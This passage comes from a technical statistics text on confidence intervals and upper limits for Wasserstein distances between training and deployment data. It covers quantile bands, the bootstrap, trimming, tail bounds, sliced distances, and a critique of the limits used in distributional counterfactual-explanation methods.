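We can compute the middle term and bound the other two. If each distribution lies on an interval of length 1, the area formula bounds each order-1 sampling error by 0.0468, with error probability α/2. The upper limit is 0.1 + 0.094 = 0.194, the same as before, and it applies to the untrimmed distance. The large-sample radius of Cohen and colleagues, about 0.035 at this error probability, lowers the limit to 0.171.

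At order 2 the triangle inequality gives a much looser upper limit, 0.53, because the general radius is the square root of 0.0468, or 0.216. This radius allows for a distribution with half its mass at each end of the interval, although the samples look nothing like that. The quantile bands use the shape of the samples, so their limit stays at 0.194.

Known ranges can also replace the infinite parts of the bands, which makes trimming unnecessary. If we know that training values lie between 0 and 1 and deployment values between 0.1 and 1.1, the bands give an upper limit of 0.192 on the untrimmed distance at order 2.

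The bands also give a tighter upper limit than the triangle inequality at order 1 if the data are concentrated. Suppose the training values spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.5 and the deployment values from 0.5 to 0.6, but we know in advance only that both distributions lie between 0 and 1. The true distance is still 0.1. A change of 0.0468 in level now moves a quantile by only 0.0047, so the upper limit from the bands is 0.109. The triangle inequality with the area formula still gives 0.194.

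In fact, the band limit can never exceed the limit that the triangle inequality gives with the same two bands. Let s_F(u) be the distance from the training quantile to the farther edge of its band, and define s_G(u) in the same way. Then

B(u) ≤ |F_n⁻¹(u) − G_m⁻¹(u)| + s_F(u) + s_G(u)

at every level. Minkowski's inequality, which is the triangle inequality for averages of r-th powers, carries this over to the distances.

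### How quickly the interval shrinks

The table gives 95% intervals at order 2 with δ = 0.05, for idealised samples of equal size. In the last two rows, the training values are half zeros and half ones.

| Deployment sample compared with training sample | True distance | 1,000 observations each | 10,000 observations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread values, no shift | 0 | 0 to 0.094 | 0 to 0.030 |
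| Evenly spread values, shifted by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.006 to 0.194 | 0.070 to 0.130 |
| Zeros and ones, no shift | 0 | 0 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Zeros and ones, with 40% of the mass moved from 1 to 0 | 0.667 | 0.583 to 0.741 | 0.642 to 0.691 |

Ten times as much data shortens most of these intervals by a factor of 3.2, as the rate n^(−1/2) implies. The exception is the pair of identical two-point samples, where the factor is only 1.8 and the rate is n^(−1/4).

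For evenly spread data, a small change in level moves the quantile by a small amount, so B(u) is at most 2b_n when the two distributions are the same. If the data are half zeros and half ones, the quantile function jumps from 0 to 1 at level 1/2. Within b_n of that level, the bands allow one quantile to be 0 and the other 1, so B(u) is 1 on an interval of length 2b_n and 0 elsewhere. The average of B^r is 2b_n/(1 − 2δ), and its r-th root shrinks like n^(−1/(2r)).

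The last row has the same jumps but a faster rate, because the true distance is far from zero. Suppose the r-th power of the distance has true value D^r and the interval allows an error e in it. Taking the root changes the distance by about

e / (r D^(r−1)) if D is well above zero, and by e^(1/r) if D = 0

In the first case, an error of order n^(−1/2) stays of that order. In the second case, the error grows. For the Wasserstein distance of order 2, for example, an error of 0.01 in the squared distance becomes an error of 0.1 in the distance.

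Manole and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. With δ fixed, the interval based on constant-width bands shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2) if J_r, the functional that measures gaps and thin regions in a density, is finite for both distributions over a slightly wider range of levels. If J_r is infinite for either distribution, the length is at most of order n^(−1/(2r)), or n^(−1/2) if the distributions are a fixed distance apart. The same formula gives the shorter interval whenever the conditions for it hold, so the user does not have to know which case applies. Trimming makes J_r finite for the normal distribution at every order, but J_r remains infinite for a distribution with a gap in the middle.

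No other method can improve on these rates by much. If an interval of length l contains the true distance, its midpoint is an estimate with an error of at most l/2. A lower bound on the error of every possible estimator therefore also limits how short a valid interval can be. Manole and colleagues get such a bound by constructing pairs of distributions that have different distances but produce samples that are hard to tell apart. The resulting minimax rates, the best possible for the least favourable pair in a class, match the lengths of their intervals up to constants and logarithmic factors. An interval can be optimal in this sense and still be several times longer than necessary, because the result concerns only the rate.

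Without trimming, the tails also affect the rate. *Minimax Rates for Estimating Powered Sliced Wasserstein Functionals* (Tran, 2026) settles most of the cases for the r-th power of the distance. For one-dimensional data, the sliced distance is the ordinary Wasserstein distance. Let ρ be the highest order for which the moments of P and Q are bounded.

- For ρ above 2r, the sample distance attains the best rate, n^(−1/2). This removes a logarithmic factor from an earlier bound by Manole and colleagues.
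- For ρ between r and 2r, the best rate is n^(−(ρ−r)/ρ). At order 2 with bounded third moments, this is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many observations.
- At ρ = 2r, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of up to (log n)^(1/4).
- At ρ = r, no estimator is consistent for all such distributions together.

Manole and colleagues expected, and Tran proves, that with heavy tails the slower rate between r and 2r remains even when P and Q are known to differ.

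### The bootstrap

The bootstrap gives a much shorter interval than the bands when its assumptions hold. It draws n values with replacement from the training sample and m from the deployment sample, recomputes the distance, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recomputed r-th powers of the distance around the original one estimates the sampling error. In the worked example at order 2 with 1,000 observations, the normal approximation behind this method gives a 95% interval of about 0.067 to 0.125, less than a third as long as the interval from the bands. The interval is shorter because errors at different quantile levels partly cancel in the average, whereas the bands allow for the maximum error at every level.

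Manole and colleagues prove that the bootstrap works in large samples for orders above 1 if both distributions have densities that stay above some positive number throughout the middle range of levels. This condition excludes point masses, gaps and even densities that touch zero at a single point. A bootstrap confidence interval also requires P and Q to differ.

The last condition is awkward for anyone who wants to show that a shift is small. To see why it is necessary, let g be the true gap at some level, and e the sampling error in it. At order 2, the sample contributes

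(g + e)² = g² + 2ge + e²

If g isn't zero, the term 2ge dominates the error in large samples, and its distribution is close to normal. If g is zero, only e² remains, which is much smaller and never negative. The bootstrap can't reproduce the distribution of e² in this second case, because the two samples it draws from always differ a little. Their gap e replaces the true gap of zero, so a resampling error e* changes the squared gap by 2ee* + e*², which has a different distribution from e².

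*Generation-Powered Inference for Distribution-Valued Outcomes* (2026) makes the same division in its limit laws. It estimates the order-2 distance between an average distribution and a fixed control, and derives a separate, non-normal limit for the case where the distance is zero. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) describes a further obstacle in several dimensions, which is that the known central limit theorem at order 2 centres the squared sample distance on its own expected value, not on the true squared distance. Subsampling is an alternative, but it requires computing the distance many times, and even one computation is demanding in several dimensions.

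### Combining the two intervals

Manole and colleagues also propose a hybrid procedure, which first computes the interval from the bands at confidence 1 − α/2. If that interval contains zero, the procedure reports it. Otherwise, it reports the bootstrap interval, also at confidence 1 − α/2. When P = Q, the bootstrap fails, but the first interval excludes zero with probability at most α/2, so the procedure rarely uses the bootstrap.

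With 10,000 observations in the worked example, the 97.5% interval from the bands is 0.068 to 0.132. It excludes zero, so the hybrid gives a bootstrap interval of about 0.089 to 0.110. With 1,000 observations, the bands at this confidence have a half-width of 0.0504, slightly more than δ. The interval then contains zero and has no upper limit, so the hybrid is worse than the plain 95% interval, which has an upper limit of 0.194.

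The hybrid's interval for the r-th power has length at most about (log n/n)^(r/2) + W_{r,δ}(P, Q)/√n, which is close to the best possible whether or not P and Q are equal. But its coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, for a fixed pair of distributions that meet the bootstrap's density conditions. The guarantee gives no minimum sample size, and distributions that are very close together may need very large samples. The interval from the bands is the better choice for an analyst who wants a radius with a proved confidence level at the actual sample size.

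### How the intervals performed in simulations

Manole and colleagues compared the three intervals on five pairs of distributions, with 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 observations in each sample. They set the confidence level to 95%, the order to 2 and δ to 0.1, and used 1,000 bootstrap resamples. For data with two or three components, they averaged over 500 random one-dimensional projections. They repeated each setting 100 times, so the observed coverage of an interval with a true coverage of 95% could easily fall anywhere from 91% to 99%. That is enough repetitions to detect serious failures, but too few to confirm that coverage is exactly 95%.

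| Pair of distributions | What happened |
|---|---|
| A mixture of two normal distributions in the plane, against a single normal | The bootstrap had valid coverage at every sample size |
| Two-point distributions on the line | The bootstrap and the hybrid covered the true distance too rarely |
| Uniform distributions on two surfaces shaped like a ring doughnut | The conditions for all three methods held |
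| Two nearly equal distributions on the line, based on normals | The bootstrap covered too rarely |
| Two mixtures of the same two distant clusters, weighted 55:45 and 50:50 | The bootstrap covered too rarely |

In the first pair, the interval from the bands sometimes included zero at 600 observations, so the average length of the hybrid interval was between those of the other two. With larger samples, its average length was nearly the same as the bootstrap interval's.

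The two-point pair shows that point masses can make a normal approximation fail even when the distance is clearly positive. Q has half its mass at 2 and half at 5. P has 1/2 + 1/(2√n) of its mass at 2 and the rest at 4, so its quantile function jumps at a slightly higher level than that of Q. Between the two jumps, the squared gap is (5 − 2)² = 9. In samples where the jumps occur in the reverse order, it is (4 − 2)² = 4. The squared distance therefore has a kink where the two jumps coincide. Because the excess over 1/2 shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error, the kink still matters however large the samples are, and no normal approximation works. Once the samples are large enough, the bands exclude zero, so the hybrid switches to the bootstrap and has the same error. The interval from the bands keeps its guarantee because it doesn't depend on a normal approximation.

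A second experiment checked the rates, using samples of 250 to 50,000. For two identical distributions with half their mass at −5 and half at 5, the interval shrank more slowly with sample size as the order rose from 1 to 16. The order made almost no difference for two identical uniform distributions from −5 to 5. At order 2, moving mass from one point to the other shortened the interval for the two-point distributions, as in the table of idealised samples. The corresponding change to the uniform distribution had little effect.

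Manole and colleagues also tried bands from the relative Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality, which in theory depend less on δ. They rarely found an improvement over the constant-width bands, and they attribute this to the constants in the inequality.

### Tests that P equals Q

There are more sensitive methods for testing only whether the distribution has shifted. In the worked example, the bands need 877 observations in each sample to exclude zero, while the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the sample distribution functions, needs about 370.

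Permutation tests use the Wasserstein distance itself. They pool the two samples, randomly reassign the labels "training" and "deployment" many times, and check whether the observed distance is unusually large compared with the distances between the relabelled samples. If P = Q, all relabellings are equally likely, so the test rejects wrongly with probability at most α at any sample size. Tran and Schreuder (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, prove that such a test can detect distances of order n^(−1/2) for distributions with bounded support, the best possible rate. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) uses the bootstrap to set the rejection threshold for the order-1 distance.

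Permutation requires independent observations, so it doesn't suit a courier whose delays cluster in bad weather. *Wasserstein-Based Test for Empirical Measure Convergence of Dependent Sequences* (2026) derives a large-sample limit for the order-1 distance between two independent sequences whose successive observations may be related. If both sequences have the same distribution, √n times this distance behaves like the area between two random curves, which are the limits of the scaled errors in the two distribution functions.

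None of these tests provides a radius. A test may fail to reject because P and Q are equal or because the samples are small, and it puts no upper limit on the distance in either case.

### Correcting the upward bias of the sample distance

The distance between two samples tends to exceed the distance between the distributions, because sampling error separates the samples even when P = Q. For two samples of n uniform values, the expected squared distance at order 2 is 1/(3(n + 1)). With 1,000 observations in each sample, the sample distance is typically about 0.018 when the true distance is zero. The bias matters less when there is a real shift. If the true distance is 0.1, the expected squared sample distance is 0.0103, compared with a true squared distance of 0.01.

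Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, estimate the bias from a second sample from P and subtract it:

(squared distance between Q_m and P_n) − (squared distance between P_n and the second sample from P)

where all three samples have the same size. If Q differs from P only by a shift in its mean, the expected value of this difference is exactly the true squared distance. It is at least the true squared distance if Q is more spread out than P, in the sense that any two quantile levels are at least as far apart under Q as under P. If Q is less spread out in the same sense, the inequality reverses and the estimate is too low on average.

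Papp and Sherlock consider this condition strong and expect that analysts usually can't verify it, although their experiments suggest a weaker one may be enough. They designed the method for Markov chain Monte Carlo, where the user can start the simulation from a deliberately wide distribution, but in the deployment problem nobody chooses Q. The bound holds only for the expected value, and their leave-one-out confidence intervals rely on large samples.

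### Checking the distance repeatedly

A monitoring team might recompute the interval every week as new deployment data arrive, and stop when the upper limit is small enough. Each interval has 95% coverage by itself, but the probability that at least one of them fails grows with the number of checks. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (2021) defines it as a sequence of sets that, with probability at least 1 − α, contain the true value at every time from the first observation onwards.

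If the number of checks is fixed in advance, we can get the same protection from the bands by dividing α equally among the checks. With ten checks and α = 0.05, the half-width at 10,000 observations rises from 0.0148 to 0.0183, and the upper limit in the worked example rises from 0.130 to 0.137.

### Using the limit inside an optimisation

Cao, Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, use the upper limit as a constraint. They aim to explain a predictive model by finding how its inputs would have to change for its outputs to follow a target distribution. For instance, a retailer might ask what pattern of discounts would produce a desired pattern of customer spending. The algorithm looks for a set of inputs that is close to the observed set and produces outputs close to the target. It requires the upper confidence limits on both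 distances to stay below chosen thresholds.

Cao and colleagues' printed limit bounds the squared order-2 distance by the average of B(u), but it should use the average of B(u)². If every value shifts by 10 units, the squared distance is 100, but with large samples the average of B(u) is only slightly above 10. The guarantee also assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The algorithm chooses the changed inputs itself, so the coverage proof doesn't apply to them.

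The other error in the printed formula is that its left-hand side is the untrimmed distance, while its right-hand side uses only levels between δ and 1 − δ. Squaring B(u) doesn't fix this. With δ = 0.05, a tenth of the probability lies outside those levels, and moving it arbitrarily far out wouldn't change the true trimmed distance.

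## Trimmed distances and the tails they leave out

A trimmed distance compares only the middle of two distributions. Munk and Czado introduced it in 1998, apart from the factor 1/(1 − 2δ). As Manole and colleagues note, it equals the ordinary Wasserstein distance between two trimmed distributions. To trim P, remove the lowest and highest fraction δ of its mass and divide what remains by 1 − 2δ, so that it adds up to 1 again. Between the δ and 1 − δ quantiles of P, the trimmed distribution function is

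F^δ(x) = (F(x) − δ) / (1 − 2δ)

and it is 0 below that range and 1 above it. This function reaches a level v exactly when F reaches δ + (1 − 2δ)v, so its quantile function at v is F⁻¹(δ + (1 − 2δ)v). If we put this and the corresponding expression for Q into the quantile formula for W_r and substitute u = δ + (1 − 2δ)v, we get the trimmed distance.

For the courier's two seasons, trimming with δ = 0.2 removes the fastest and slowest delivery from each, leaving times of 3, 5 and 6 days in one season and 3, 6 and 8 days in the other. The distance falls from 2 days to 1 at order 1, and from 2.9 days to 1.3 at order 2, mostly because the 6-day gap between the slowest deliveries no longer counts. Trimming can also raise the distance, as it does when two distributions differ only in the middle, because the same gaps are then averaged over fewer levels.

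For a fixed δ, the trimmed distance still obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be zero for two different distributions.

### How much has to be trimmed

The upper limit from the constant-width bands is finite without further assumptions only if δ exceeds the half-width b_n of both bands, so the smaller sample determines how much we have to trim. Some trimming is unavoidable whatever the method, for the same reason that a band can't have finite limits at the most extreme levels. If Q has a mass p, slightly above δ, at a very distant point, all m deployment observations miss it with probability (1 − p)^m, and any finite limit is then too small. A method that always gives a finite limit therefore keeps its confidence level only if (1 − p)^m is at most α for every p above δ, which requires

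δ ≥ 1 − α^(1/m)

The table compares the two requirements at 95% confidence, for samples of equal size.

| Observations in each sample | Smallest δ with constant-width bands | Total probability ignored | No method can use a δ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.148 | 29.6% | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 9.4% | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 3.0% | 0.0003 |

The constant-width bands need far more trimming than the minimum because they don't narrow in the tails. They need about 22,000 observations in each sample to get δ down to 0.01. With Berk-Jones bands and 1,000 observations, δ only has to be a little above 0.0075.

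### A rare catastrophe

Let P have all its mass at 0, and let Q have mass p < δ at a distant point M > 0 and the rest at 0. The quantile function of Q is 0 up to level 1 − p and M above it. The trimmed distance compares quantiles only up to level 1 − δ, which is below the jump, so it is 0 at every order, while the true distance of order r is p^(1/r) M. If 1% of the mass lies at M = 1,000, then W_1 is 10 and W_2 is 100. Because M can be arbitrarily large, a bound on the trimmed distance does not bound the true distance.

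This can happen even when the catastrophe appears in the data. Suppose exactly 1% of the deployment sample lies at 1,000, and take δ = 0.05. With 1,000 observations in each sample, the upper curve for Q at level u is the sample quantile at u + 0.0468. It reaches the ten extreme observations when u is above 0.943, so they affect a small part of the trimmed range, and the upper limit at order 1 is 7.6. With 10,000 observations in each sample, the shift is 0.0148. The upper curve then stays at 0 throughout the trimmed range, so the limit is 0, although the deployment sample contains a hundred observations at 1,000. The larger samples make the limit on the trimmed distance more accurate, but the limit no longer reflects the extreme values.

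### Limits that include the tails

To bound the ordinary distance, we need information about the tails that the sample doesn't provide. In the simplest case, we know the range, and its endpoints replace the infinite parts of the bands. We can then average B(u), the largest gap the bands allow at level u, over all levels.

Take the evenly spread samples with a shift of 0.1 and 1,000 observations each, and suppose we know that all values lie between 0 and 1.1. In the middle, B(u) is 0.1 + 2b_n, or 0.194. In the lowest 4.7% of levels, the lower curve for the training data can't go below 0, so B(u) falls to 0.147 at level 0. The same happens at the top, where the upper curve for the deployment data stops at 1.1. The average is

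0.1 + 2b_n − b_n² = 0.191

This is slightly below the limit of 0.194 on the trimmed distance, and it covers the tails too. The result depends on how tight the known range is. Each extra unit at the top adds b_n to the limit, so a range from 0 to 10 would give 0.61. The largest observation can't serve as the endpoint, because P or Q may have mass beyond it.

Often we know only one endpoint. Delivery times, for example, can't be negative but may have no upper limit. The lower tail then needs no trimming, and only the upper tail needs a further assumption.

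If somebody has reported a limit U on the trimmed distance without the bands behind it, a cruder correction is available. The tails contain a fraction 2δ of the levels, and no gap there can exceed the length D of the range. So

W_r(P, Q)^r ≤ (1 − 2δ) U^r + 2δ D^r

With δ = 0.05, U = 0.194 and D = 1.1, this gives 0.174 + 0.110 = 0.284 at order 1. Putting the endpoints into the bands always gives a limit at least as tight, because B(u) is then at most D in the tails and usually much smaller.

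When the range is unknown, a bound on a moment can take its place. Choose a central value c and an order s above r, and suppose we know that

( E|X − c|^s )^(1/s) ≤ K_P under P, and ≤ K_Q under Q

Hölder's inequality limits how much a small fraction of levels can contribute to an average when a higher moment is bounded. For P, the integral of |F⁻¹(u) − c|^r over the two tails is at most (2δ)^(1−r/s) K_P^r, and the same holds for Q. Adding the r-th roots by Minkowski's inequality gives

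W_r(P, Q)^r ≤ (1 − 2δ) U^r + (2δ)^(1−r/s) (K_P + K_Q)^r

The next table shows all of these limits for the same samples. For the moment bounds, we use c = 0.55 and assume we know the moments of the two uniform distributions exactly.

| Information about the tails | Upper limit on W_1 | Upper limit on W_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints 0 and 1.1, used in the bands | 0.191 | 0.192 |
| Length of range 1.1, added to the trimmed limit | 0.284 | 0.393 |
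| Fourth moments | 0.296 | 0.427 |
| Second moments | 0.360 | 0.614 |
| True distance | 0.1 | 0.1 |

As s grows, K_P and K_Q both approach 0.55, the largest possible distance from c, and the moment bound becomes the crude correction. When s equals r, the exponent of 2δ is zero, so the tail term stays the same however little we trim. This is why second moments help so little at order 2.

The rare-catastrophe example shows that we can't improve the exponent. If Q has mass p at M = K/p^(1/s) and the rest at 0, its moment about 0 is exactly K, and pM^r = p^(1−r/s) K^r. When p is just below δ, this differs from the tail term only by a constant factor. At order 1 with second moments, the tail term shrinks like the square root of δ. If δ is as small as the constant-width bands allow, the term shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many observations. With Berk-Jones bands, δ can shrink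 roughly like 1/n, so the rate improves to about n^(−1/2).

The moment bound, like the range, has to come from outside the data, because a sample that misses the mass at M also gives a harmless-looking estimate of the moments.

### Explaining a model with whole distributions

Cao and colleagues use trimmed upper limits to compute counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for a model to give a different output, such as how much less a loan applicant would have to borrow to be classed as low risk. They change a whole set of cases together, whereas most methods change one case at a time.

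Their algorithm minimises a weighted sum of two squared distances:

(1 − η) × (distance between new and original inputs) + η × (distance between new outputs and target)

For the outputs, this is the squared distance of order 2. For inputs with several features, it is the average of that squared distance over random one-dimensional projections. In each round, the algorithm finds the optimal transport plans for the current inputs, computes an upper confidence limit on each distance, resets η, and moves the inputs in the direction that reduces the sum. If only one distance has an upper limit above its threshold, η puts all the weight on that distance. If both limits are too high, the distance whose limit exceeds its threshold by more gets more weight. If both are acceptable, the distance whose limit is closer to its threshold gets more. The range allowed for η narrows over time so that the weights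 settle. At the end, the algorithm returns the new inputs only if both limits are within their thresholds.

Cao and colleagues tested it on two credit datasets (HELOC and German Credit), the COMPAS criminal-risk data and cardiovascular disease records. In the main comparison, they took cases that a model had put in class 0 and looked for changes that would move them all to class 1. The table gives the results for a neural network on HELOC, averaged over ten runs.

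| Method | Cases that reach class 1 | Squared distance between old and new inputs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 98% | 0.20 | 632 |
| DiCE, which changes cases one by one | 80% | 0.32 | 7,235 |
| Globe, which shifts the whole group | 96% | 8.52 | 5 |
| AReS, which applies rules to subgroups | 2% | 0.00 | 12 |

Of the methods that reached the target for most cases, their method changed the inputs least. With a support vector machine on the same data, three methods succeeded for every case, and theirs again had the smallest input distance, at 0.34 compared with 0.51 for DiCE and 13.7 for Globe.

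On German Credit, Cao and colleagues started from 100 applicants and reduced the average predicted risk from 31.3% to 17.5%. The changes showed that, oddly, a larger loan lowered the predicted risk for younger applicants. They trace this to the many young people in the data who took small loans and were labelled high risk because of their age. The model had linked the risk to small loans instead of age.

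These experiments test the search but don't measure how often the upper limits exceed the true distances, so the support for those limits comes from the proof.

### What the proof establishes

As described earlier, the printed limit leaves out a square and bounds an untrimmed distance by a trimmed average. Cao and colleagues describe squaring the largest gap before integrating it in their appendix, but the formula that follows omits this step. The effect of the missing square depends on the units. If a classifier's outputs are probabilities, B(u) is never above 1, so leaving out the square makes the limit larger than necessary. For example, a constant gap of 0.2 gives 0.2 instead of 0.04. The numerical inputs are standardised to a standard deviation of 1, but gaps between them can still be larger than 1, in which case leaving out the square can make the limit too low.

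The stated confidence level is also too high. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.1 and give each limit a confidence of 1 − α/2, or 95%. With their half-width of √(log(4/α)/(2n)), each sample's upper and lower curves each fail with probability at most α/4. Their proof counts only the two upper curves, which gives a total of α/2. But B(u) is the larger of the two differences between one sample's upper curve and the other's lower curve, so in general all four curves have to hold. The four probabilities add up to α, so the argument proves a confidence of only 90%.

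The 95% confidence level is correct only when one distribution's true quantile function is at least as high as the other's at every level, because then only the upper curve of the first and the lower curve of the second matter. This is the case for the outputs when the target is class 1 for everybody. For other targets, changing the 4 in the half-width to an 8 restores 95% confidence and makes the bands 9% wider.

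The argument establishes the upper limit of Manole and colleagues at order 2. This limit bounds the trimmed distance with confidence 1 − α for independent observations from two fixed distributions. For outputs that lie between 0 and 1, we can put these endpoints into the bands and average over all levels, which gives a limit on the untrimmed distance that Cao and colleagues wanted. For inputs without a known range, we need a moment bound or must keep the trimming. With 100 cases and α = 0.1, the half-width of the bands is 0.136, so an assumption-free limit has to leave out more than 27% of the probability.

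None of these corrections makes the edited inputs independent observations. A fixed rule for changing inputs would avoid this problem, because new cases changed by such a rule are still independent draws. An analyst could develop the rule on one sample, apply it to new cases and compute the limit from those. But the algorithm produces only a list of edited cases, with no rule for editing others.

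### Searching without gradients

The algorithm needs gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to a small change in each input. Random forests and boosted trees, which are common for tabular data, have outputs that jump, so they don't provide useful gradients. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient step with a search that needs only the model's outputs.

The transport cost is a sum over cases, so the search can calculate how much each case contributes to the weighted sum of distances. It selects the k cases that contribute most and generates many edited versions of them. The random edits favour directions that move the inputs closer to the original distribution. The version with the lowest weighted sum becomes the starting point for the next round. The current set is always among the candidates, so for a fixed η the sum can't rise.

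Gu and colleagues call this sum a certified objective, but it contains only the distances between samples. The upper confidence limits are used to set η during the search and in the final check. Gu and colleagues copy these limits as printed, including the errors, and state that both hold together with probability at least 1 − α/2. Even if each limit held with that probability, both would be guaranteed to hold together only with probability at least 1 − α.

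They compared the methods on COMPAS, HELOC and German Credit. For tree-based models, the new search gave a squared distance between outputs and target of 0.141 on COMPAS, 0.160 on HELOC and 0.229 on German Credit. They describe these as the lowest values in every such comparison, but in their own results Globe reached 0.114 on HELOC. Globe's squared input distance there was 6.66, against 0.05 for the new search, so the new search still offers the better compromise.

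For models with gradients, neither algorithm was consistently better. On German Credit, the new search had a smaller squared output distance than the gradient method (0.103 against 0.521) but a larger input distance (0.047 against 0.021). On HELOC, the gradient method came closer to the target but changed the inputs more. These averages cover only two kinds of model and have wide error margins. The preference for small input changes clearly helps. Removing it in a separate HELOC test raised the squared input distance from 0.096 to 0.160 and barely affected the outputs.

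Each run used 50 cases, which is very few for a confidence band. At α = 0.1 the half-width is 0.192, so without known endpoints a finite limit has to leave out more than 38% of the probability. Even with known endpoints of 0 and 1, two identical samples of evenly spread outputs would give a corrected limit of 0.12 on the squared distance. That is almost as large as some of the distances reported for tree-based models, so at this sample size the limit mostly reflects sampling error. Using δ = 0.05 at the same α would require at least 738 cases. In a timing test on COMPAS, the search took about a minute with 50 cases and more than eight minutes with 200.

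### Trimming the data instead of the distance

In *Distributionally robust stochastic programs with side information based on trimmings*, Esteban-Pérez and Morales (2020) instead trim the data before measuring an ordinary Wasserstein distance. If κ is the share of mass kept, a trimming of the sample is any reweighting that gives each of the n observations a weight of at most 1/(nκ). With κ = 0.8, each of the courier's five deliveries can have a weight of up to 0.25 instead of 0.2, so we can drop any one of them or reduce the weights of several. The observations that lose weight don't have to be extreme.

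The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a given distance of at least one trimming. Esteban-Pérez and Morales developed it for decisions that depend on side information. Suppose the courier wants to set a promise for rainy days, which make up a fifth of all days. We get the distribution for rainy days by removing the dry days from the joint distribution of weather and delivery times and multiplying the remaining probabilities by five, so it is a trimming of the joint distribution with κ = 0.2. Esteban-Pérez and Morales also require every distribution in the ambiguity set to describe rainy days only.

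The sample isn't the joint distribution, so the set also needs a radius. Take a transport plan between the sample and the joint distribution, and keep only the part that ends on rainy days. Its cost is at most the cost of the whole plan, and rescaling it to a total mass of 1 multiplies it by 1/κ. The radius that covers sampling error for the joint distribution therefore has to be multiplied by

1/κ^(1/r)

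For the rainy days, this is a factor of 5 at order 1 and about 2.2 at order 2. Esteban-Pérez and Morales prove that if κ is known and the joint distribution has light tails, the optimal worst-case cost is, with the chosen confidence, at least the decision's expected cost on a rainy day. They get the radius from the Fournier-Guillin inequality, so it has the same unspecified constants, and its rate depends on the combined number of features and outcomes. The set is empty unless the radius is also large enough to move the nearest observations, up to a share κ of the sample, into the rainy-day category.

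A trimmed distance ignores the tails of both P and Q, so Q can have a small mass anywhere without increasing the distance. If we trim only the data, all of Q still counts. In the rare-catastrophe example, trimming a sample of zeros leaves only zeros, and their order-1 distance from Q is pM. A set with a finite radius therefore excludes Q when M is large enough.

In the reverse case, the true values are all 0, but a faulty instrument has recorded 1% of the sample as 1,000. An ordinary Wasserstein ball of order 1 needs a radius of 10 to contain the true distribution, and a larger recording error would require a larger radius. With κ = 0.99, one of the trimmings drops the faulty records, and its distance from the true distribution is 0. Trimming the data therefore makes an ambiguity set robust to outliers. More generally, if at least a share κ of the observations come from P and the rest from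 anywhere, P is a trimming of the mixture that produced the data. The analyst has to know a lower limit on that share, since the sample doesn't show which records are faulty.

Decisions remain at least as cautious with this protection, because the opponent chooses the trimming and keeps the observations with the highest losses. With κ = 0.8 and no transport, the opponent in the courier's problem drops a parcel that arrived on time and gives the 9-day delivery a weight of 0.25, which raises the worst-case cost of a 6-day promise from €2.40 to €2.55. In the example with the faulty instrument, the untrimmed sample is an allowed trimming, so the set contains both the true distribution and the corrupted one. To exclude the corrupted one, the analyst has to add a known range or a bound on a moment, the same kind of information that a trimmed distance needs to limit the tails.

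## Data with many dimensions: projections and sliced distances

To compute a quantile function, we have to sort the data, but vectors, such as 100 medical measurements from each patient, have no natural order. To use the one-dimensional methods, we therefore have to reduce each vector x to a single number, such as the loss from a decision or a linear score v·x, the sum of the components of x weighted by v.

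### One decision at a time

The earlier quantile band for the losses of one fixed decision has the same width in any dimension. If the loss depends on x only through a linear score fixed in advance, we can also use a sample from Q to bound the distance between the two distributions of scores. The slope bound then limits how much the expected loss can change.

Suppose instead that we choose the decision using the same data. Take 1,000 patients with 1,000 continuous measurements each, all unrelated to the outcome. A linear formula with 1,000 coefficients can match all 1,000 outcomes exactly, so every loss in the sample is zero. The one-sided 95% band then implies that at least 96% of new patients will also have zero loss, when practically none will if the outcome is continuous.

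One remedy is to compute the band on fresh data. Otherwise the bound has to cover every decision we might have chosen. Dividing α by the number of candidates works only for a finite list. To cover all linear scores, we have to bound the error in the share of observations with v·x ≤ t for every v and t together, and this error is of order √(d/n) in d dimensions. In the patient example, no such bound can help. Any 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions lie on a common hyperplane, so in some direction they all have the same score t. The sample distribution function in that direction jumps from 0 to 1 at t, so it differs from the true one, which is continuous, by at least 1/2.

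### Averaging over random directions

The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids choosing a direction by averaging over all of them. For a direction v, meaning a vector of length 1, let P_v and Q_v be the distributions of v·X under P and Q. Then

SW_r(P, Q) = ( average over all directions v of W_r(P_v, Q_v)^r )^(1/r)

Manole and colleagues trim each one-dimensional distance by δ and build a confidence interval for the result as follows:

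1. Draw N random directions without looking at the data, and project both samples onto each.
2. In each direction, compute the one-dimensional interval with error probability α/N.
3. Average the r-th powers of the N lower limits and take the r-th root, then do the same with the upper limits.

With probability at least 1 − α, all N intervals hold simultaneously and the final interval contains the average distance over these N directions. This is true for every P, Q and N at the actual sample sizes. The half-width of each band becomes √(log(4N/α)/(2n)). With 1,000 observations and α = 0.05, it is 0.047 for one direction, 0.067 for 100 and 0.082 for 10,000.

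The coverage guarantee for the sliced distance itself is weaker, because N random directions only estimate the average over all directions. Manole and colleagues prove that the coverage is at least 1 − α in the limit as N grows, if certain moments are bounded. But the bands widen as N grows. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 observations of unbounded data, the upper limit is infinite beyond about 6 million directions, so coverage is then trivial.

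If projected values can never differ by more than D, we can get a guarantee at finite N from Hoeffding's inequality. We add

D^r √( log(1/α′) / (2N) )

to the r-th power of the upper limit and α′ to the error probability. For D = 1, N = 10,000 and α′ = 0.01, this adds 0.015.

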